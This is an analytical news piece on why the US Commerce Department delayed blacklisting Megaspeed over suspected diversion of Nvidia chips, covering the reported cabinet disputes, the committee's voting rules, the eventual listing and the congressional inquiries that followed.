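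BIS could probably have listed Megaspeed soon after the June inspection. To list a company, it needs only "reasonable cause to believe," based on specific facts, that the company poses a significant risk of acting against American interests (Federal Register, 2025). That is a much lower standard than a prosecutor has to meet. Investigators' suspicions were strong enough for the Justice Department to take the case, so they were probably strong enough for a listing too.

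### What Axios reported

The Megaspeed case reached the cabinet in May 2026, when Trump and other officials received a highly classified memo about Jensen Huang's relationship with Alice Huang, the suspected Chinese agent. Afterward, Bessent, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth and the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, pressed Lutnick and Kessler to act, "and they were refusing," a source told Caputo and Curi.

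According to the same account, which is based on six unnamed sources, Trump approved action against suspected diversion in May, in August and on November 5. That day, Lutnick met Bessent, Hegseth, Rubio and Trade Representative Greer in the White House Situation Room. Bessent asked why Commerce had resisted the restrictions, particularly on Megaspeed, and the others sided with Bessent. Lutnick seemed to agree but muttered, "I need to check with the president." Someone suggested asking Trump that day, and the group went to the Oval Office.

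Trump phoned Elon Musk, who supported the restrictions. Lutnick warned that they "will start a trade war with China," and the others replied that China was already doing what he feared. Trump said, "Let's get it done." Outside the room, Lutnick offered to develop some options and come back. The others told him the decision had been made, but six days later Commerce still hadn't acted.

Kristen Eichamer, a Commerce spokesperson, denied that Bessent had confronted Lutnick but didn't immediately comment on the other claims, including the alleged delay.

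Bessent made the disagreement public on November 13, when he told CNBC that Treasury, State, the trade representative's office and "War," the administration's name for the Defense Department, had favored listing Megaspeed for months. He added, "Commerce has the pen" (Lotz, 2026, *Bessent puts Megaspeed heat on Lutnick*). Asked about the Situation Room, he said officials don't repeat conversations held there. His statement is the best evidence of the dispute because he made it under his own name. But he was on one side of the dispute, and he didn't confirm that Trump had approved action three times.

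One of the anonymous officials also said that Lutnick had once met Trump privately to change his mind about the restrictions. If Lutnick succeeded, Trump had withdrawn an approval and Lutnick was not disobeying him. It is also unclear what Trump approved each time. The sources describe action against companies suspected of diversion, which could have meant listing Megaspeed, listing several firms or writing a new rule.

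### Why didn't the other departments outvote Commerce?

The End-User Review Committee (ERC) adds companies to the blacklist by majority vote. Of Bessent's four agencies, only State and Defense always have a vote. The trade representative has none, and Treasury takes part only "where appropriate," according to the Federal Register. If Treasury took part, it could have formed a three-to-two majority with State and Defense. Otherwise, State and Defense would have needed the vote of Energy, an agency Bessent didn't mention.

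Even a tie would not necessarily have kept Megaspeed off the blacklist, because Commerce's opponents could have taken the matter as far as the president, who agreed with them if the Axios account is right.

But Commerce controls when a proposal goes to the committee and when BIS publishes the result, so it can delay a listing before or after the vote. House Republicans had complained about the same power in the case of Yangtze Memory.

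Bessent's remark about the pen is consistent with either kind of delay. It is also consistent with an explanation less favorable to his side, that no department had formally proposed listing Megaspeed. The published accounts mention no proposal or ERC vote before November. Cabinet secretaries may have argued about the company in the Situation Room without telling their representatives on the committee to start the procedure. If so, they would share the blame, although a secretary who believed the president had already ordered the listing might have seen no need for a vote.

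Commerce could also have acted more quietly by sending an "is informed" letter, which could have stopped a particular supplier from shipping to Megaspeed without publicly offending Beijing. Nobody has said whether BIS sent one.

### Did Commerce have good reasons to wait?

A request from prosecutors is a weak explanation for the delay. Prosecutors sometimes want other agencies to hold off so that a suspect doesn't destroy evidence or move money, but Megaspeed had known about the investigation since at least June 2025, when agents questioned its chief executive. The joint statement includes no claim that Justice asked for a delay, and BIS eventually listed the company while the criminal case was still open. Prosecutors could have asked in private, though, and if they did, Lutnick would have a good defense.

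The trade truce explains more, but only for part of the 17 months between the inspection and the listing.

| Period | Was BIS adding other firms to the Entity List? | Reported pressure to act on Megaspeed |
|---|---|---|
| June to early October 2025 | Yes, until October 9 | None |
| October 2025 to April 2026 | No | Cotton's letter |
| May to November 2026 | No | Several cabinet members |

In the first period, BIS was still listing companies, so a freeze can't explain why it left out Megaspeed. The handover to the Justice Department or caution about the evidence is a more plausible explanation. In the year after Trump and Xi agreed to the truce at the end of October, BIS listed no companies, so a freeze could explain Megaspeed's absence.

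Lutnick's fear of retaliation was reasonable, since China had responded to the affiliates rule in 2025 by restricting magnet exports. But blacklisting Megaspeed would have been a much smaller step than imposing that rule or blacklisting DeepSeek, which the administration also left off the list. Megaspeed was also registered in Singapore, so Beijing would have had more trouble presenting its listing as an attack on China.

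Trade relations may not have been Lutnick's only concern. When officials asked Oracle to cancel a $7 billion deal to lease chips to Tencent, Kessler said that Lutnick had issues with this because it would halt shipment of 100,000 advanced Nvidia chips, according to a New York Times report cited by Rogelberg. Lutnick reportedly said he didn't understand the rush. He seems to have been more concerned about losing an American sale than about the truce, although canceling the deal could have annoyed Beijing too. Lutnick didn't favor every sale. For example, he had helped talk Trump out of offering Xi Blackwell chips in 2025.

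### The listing

BIS filed its notice on November 23 and published it two days later. Besides Megaspeed, BIS listed MSFusion, PT Megaspeed International and Speedmatrix in Malaysia, Apex Enterprise Solutions and Swiftdata in Singapore, and Megaspeed's company in Thailand. Supplying any of them with items covered by the export regulations now requires a license, with a presumption of denial. BIS had to name the subsidiaries individually because it had suspended the affiliates rule.

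The notice alleges only a "significant risk" of diversion, which is legally sufficient and avoids committing the government to an accusation that prosecutors haven't made. But the delay is harder to defend because BIS didn't need to wait for proof.

*Megaspeed on US blacklist* (Liang, 2026) describes the other six as related firms, but Reuters reports that one of them, Apex, belongs to Alibaba. Alibaba said that Apex had never diverted restricted chips and that it would pursue all legal avenues. By May, BIS had approved 75,000 AI chips for Alibaba itself, so it apparently considered the parent an acceptable customer but later judged the Singapore subsidiary a diversion risk. The two decisions may rest on different evidence, but BIS hasn't explained why they differ.

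Political pressure over Megaspeed grew between August and November, though nothing made public suggests that the evidence against it changed much. By November, the spying allegations had become front-page news, Bessent had blamed Commerce on television, and Reuters had reported that White House officials were considering whether to remove Lutnick. Commerce posted the notice hours after Nvidia reinstated Jensen Huang, according to *US blacklists Megaspeed, targeting firm central to Nvidia crisis* (2026). Listing Megaspeed let the administration look strict on the day its favored executive returned, but the timing could also be a coincidence.

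The harm from the delay depends on what Megaspeed received after June 2025. Nvidia, whose chips were the main concern, had already stopped selling to it. A listing would also have bound AMD, server makers and resellers, and covered spare parts and related companies that Nvidia might not have recognized. The delay was a serious security failure if resellers kept supplying Megaspeed, but if few chips arrived, it mattered mostly because it showed that Commerce could hold up what other departments wanted. Neither Nvidia nor the government has published figures on what Megaspeed received.

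A listing also doesn't recover chips that Megaspeed already has. Washington needs help from the countries where the chips are to get them back. Singapore doesn't enforce other countries' unilateral export restrictions, but it can act against violations of its own law, and its investigation continues. Prime Minister Lawrence Wong said after the listing that Singapore didn't want to be "used and abused as a conduit" for avoiding American controls.

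### The congressional inquiries

Cotton's October 2025 letter did not get Megaspeed blacklisted, but after the November reports, senators from both parties criticized Commerce. Democrat Maria Cantwell challenged its handling of Megaspeed, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Justice Department Leads Criminal Probe Into Megaspeed Chip Sales* (2026). Republican John Kennedy said Lutnick should explain "in front of God and country" why he had chosen to sell advanced chips.

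Jensen Huang was the first to answer questions, in a 12-hour closed interview on December 1 with members of the House Foreign Affairs and China committees. In his prepared statement, which *Willful blindness* (Curi, 2026) describes, he said, "Megaspeed did not divert chips to China, to the best of my knowledge." He also said he believed that Nvidia had followed the export laws and had not sold restricted chips to customers it thought were diverting them. He denied giving Alice Huang confidential information and said he hadn't believed she was a Chinese agent.

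A top House Republican said after the interview that Huang had "recanted" his earlier position that there was little or no smuggling into China. Huang could believe both that smuggling exists and that Megaspeed wasn't involved. But Nvidia had stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025, and it would help to know whether its staff had become suspicious or it was only reacting to the government's request for records. According to Brian Mast, the Foreign Affairs chairman, Huang answered most questions, including those about Megaspeed's business model, with "I don't know" or "I don't recall." Mast called this "willful blindness." That is a politician's summary of a private interview, and a chief executive may not know how one customer operates, though Megaspeed was a large one.

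Members also asked about the White House. Representative Gregory Meeks said that it had given Huang guidance about his testimony and that the administration had solicited Nvidia's donation to the ballroom. Both claims make it harder for the administration to present itself as a neutral investigator, though neither explains the delay over Megaspeed.

The Senate Banking Committee questioned Huang in public on December 3. Chairman Tim Scott told him that national security "is still being jeopardized" and demanded that Nvidia preserve its records (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Scott condemned both chip smuggling and Chinese companies' remote use of chips in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand. The distinction between smuggling and remote use matters for Megaspeed because much of the remote use was lawful at the time. Elizabeth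 Warren, the committee's top Democrat, asked why "our government" had let Huang put profits ahead of security, a question Lutnick is better placed to answer.

Lutnick had agreed to appear on December 10 and then withdrew. *US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to Testify on Nvidia Chip Exports* (2026) reports that Scott called this "troubling and potentially telling," threatened to compel him to appear, and ordered the preservation of documents about Nvidia, Megaspeed and the server maker Super Micro. Late on December 1, a White House official said Lutnick would appear after all. EconoTimes' *Commerce Secretary Lutnick Agrees to Testify Over Nvidia’s China-Related Chips* (2026) reports that, according to three people familiar with the talks, the White House had first directed him not to attend. Senators may therefore have learned little about Lutnick from his withdrawal.

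Lutnick is now due to give a sworn, transcribed interview on December 17 (Stanciuc, 2026, *Lutnick looks forward to ‘clearing the air’ on Nvidia on 17 December*). He can describe his private conversations with Trump, which probably left few records. The ERC's files should be more reliable on the narrower dispute, since they would show when any department proposed listing Megaspeed, when Commerce circulated the proposal and how each member voted.
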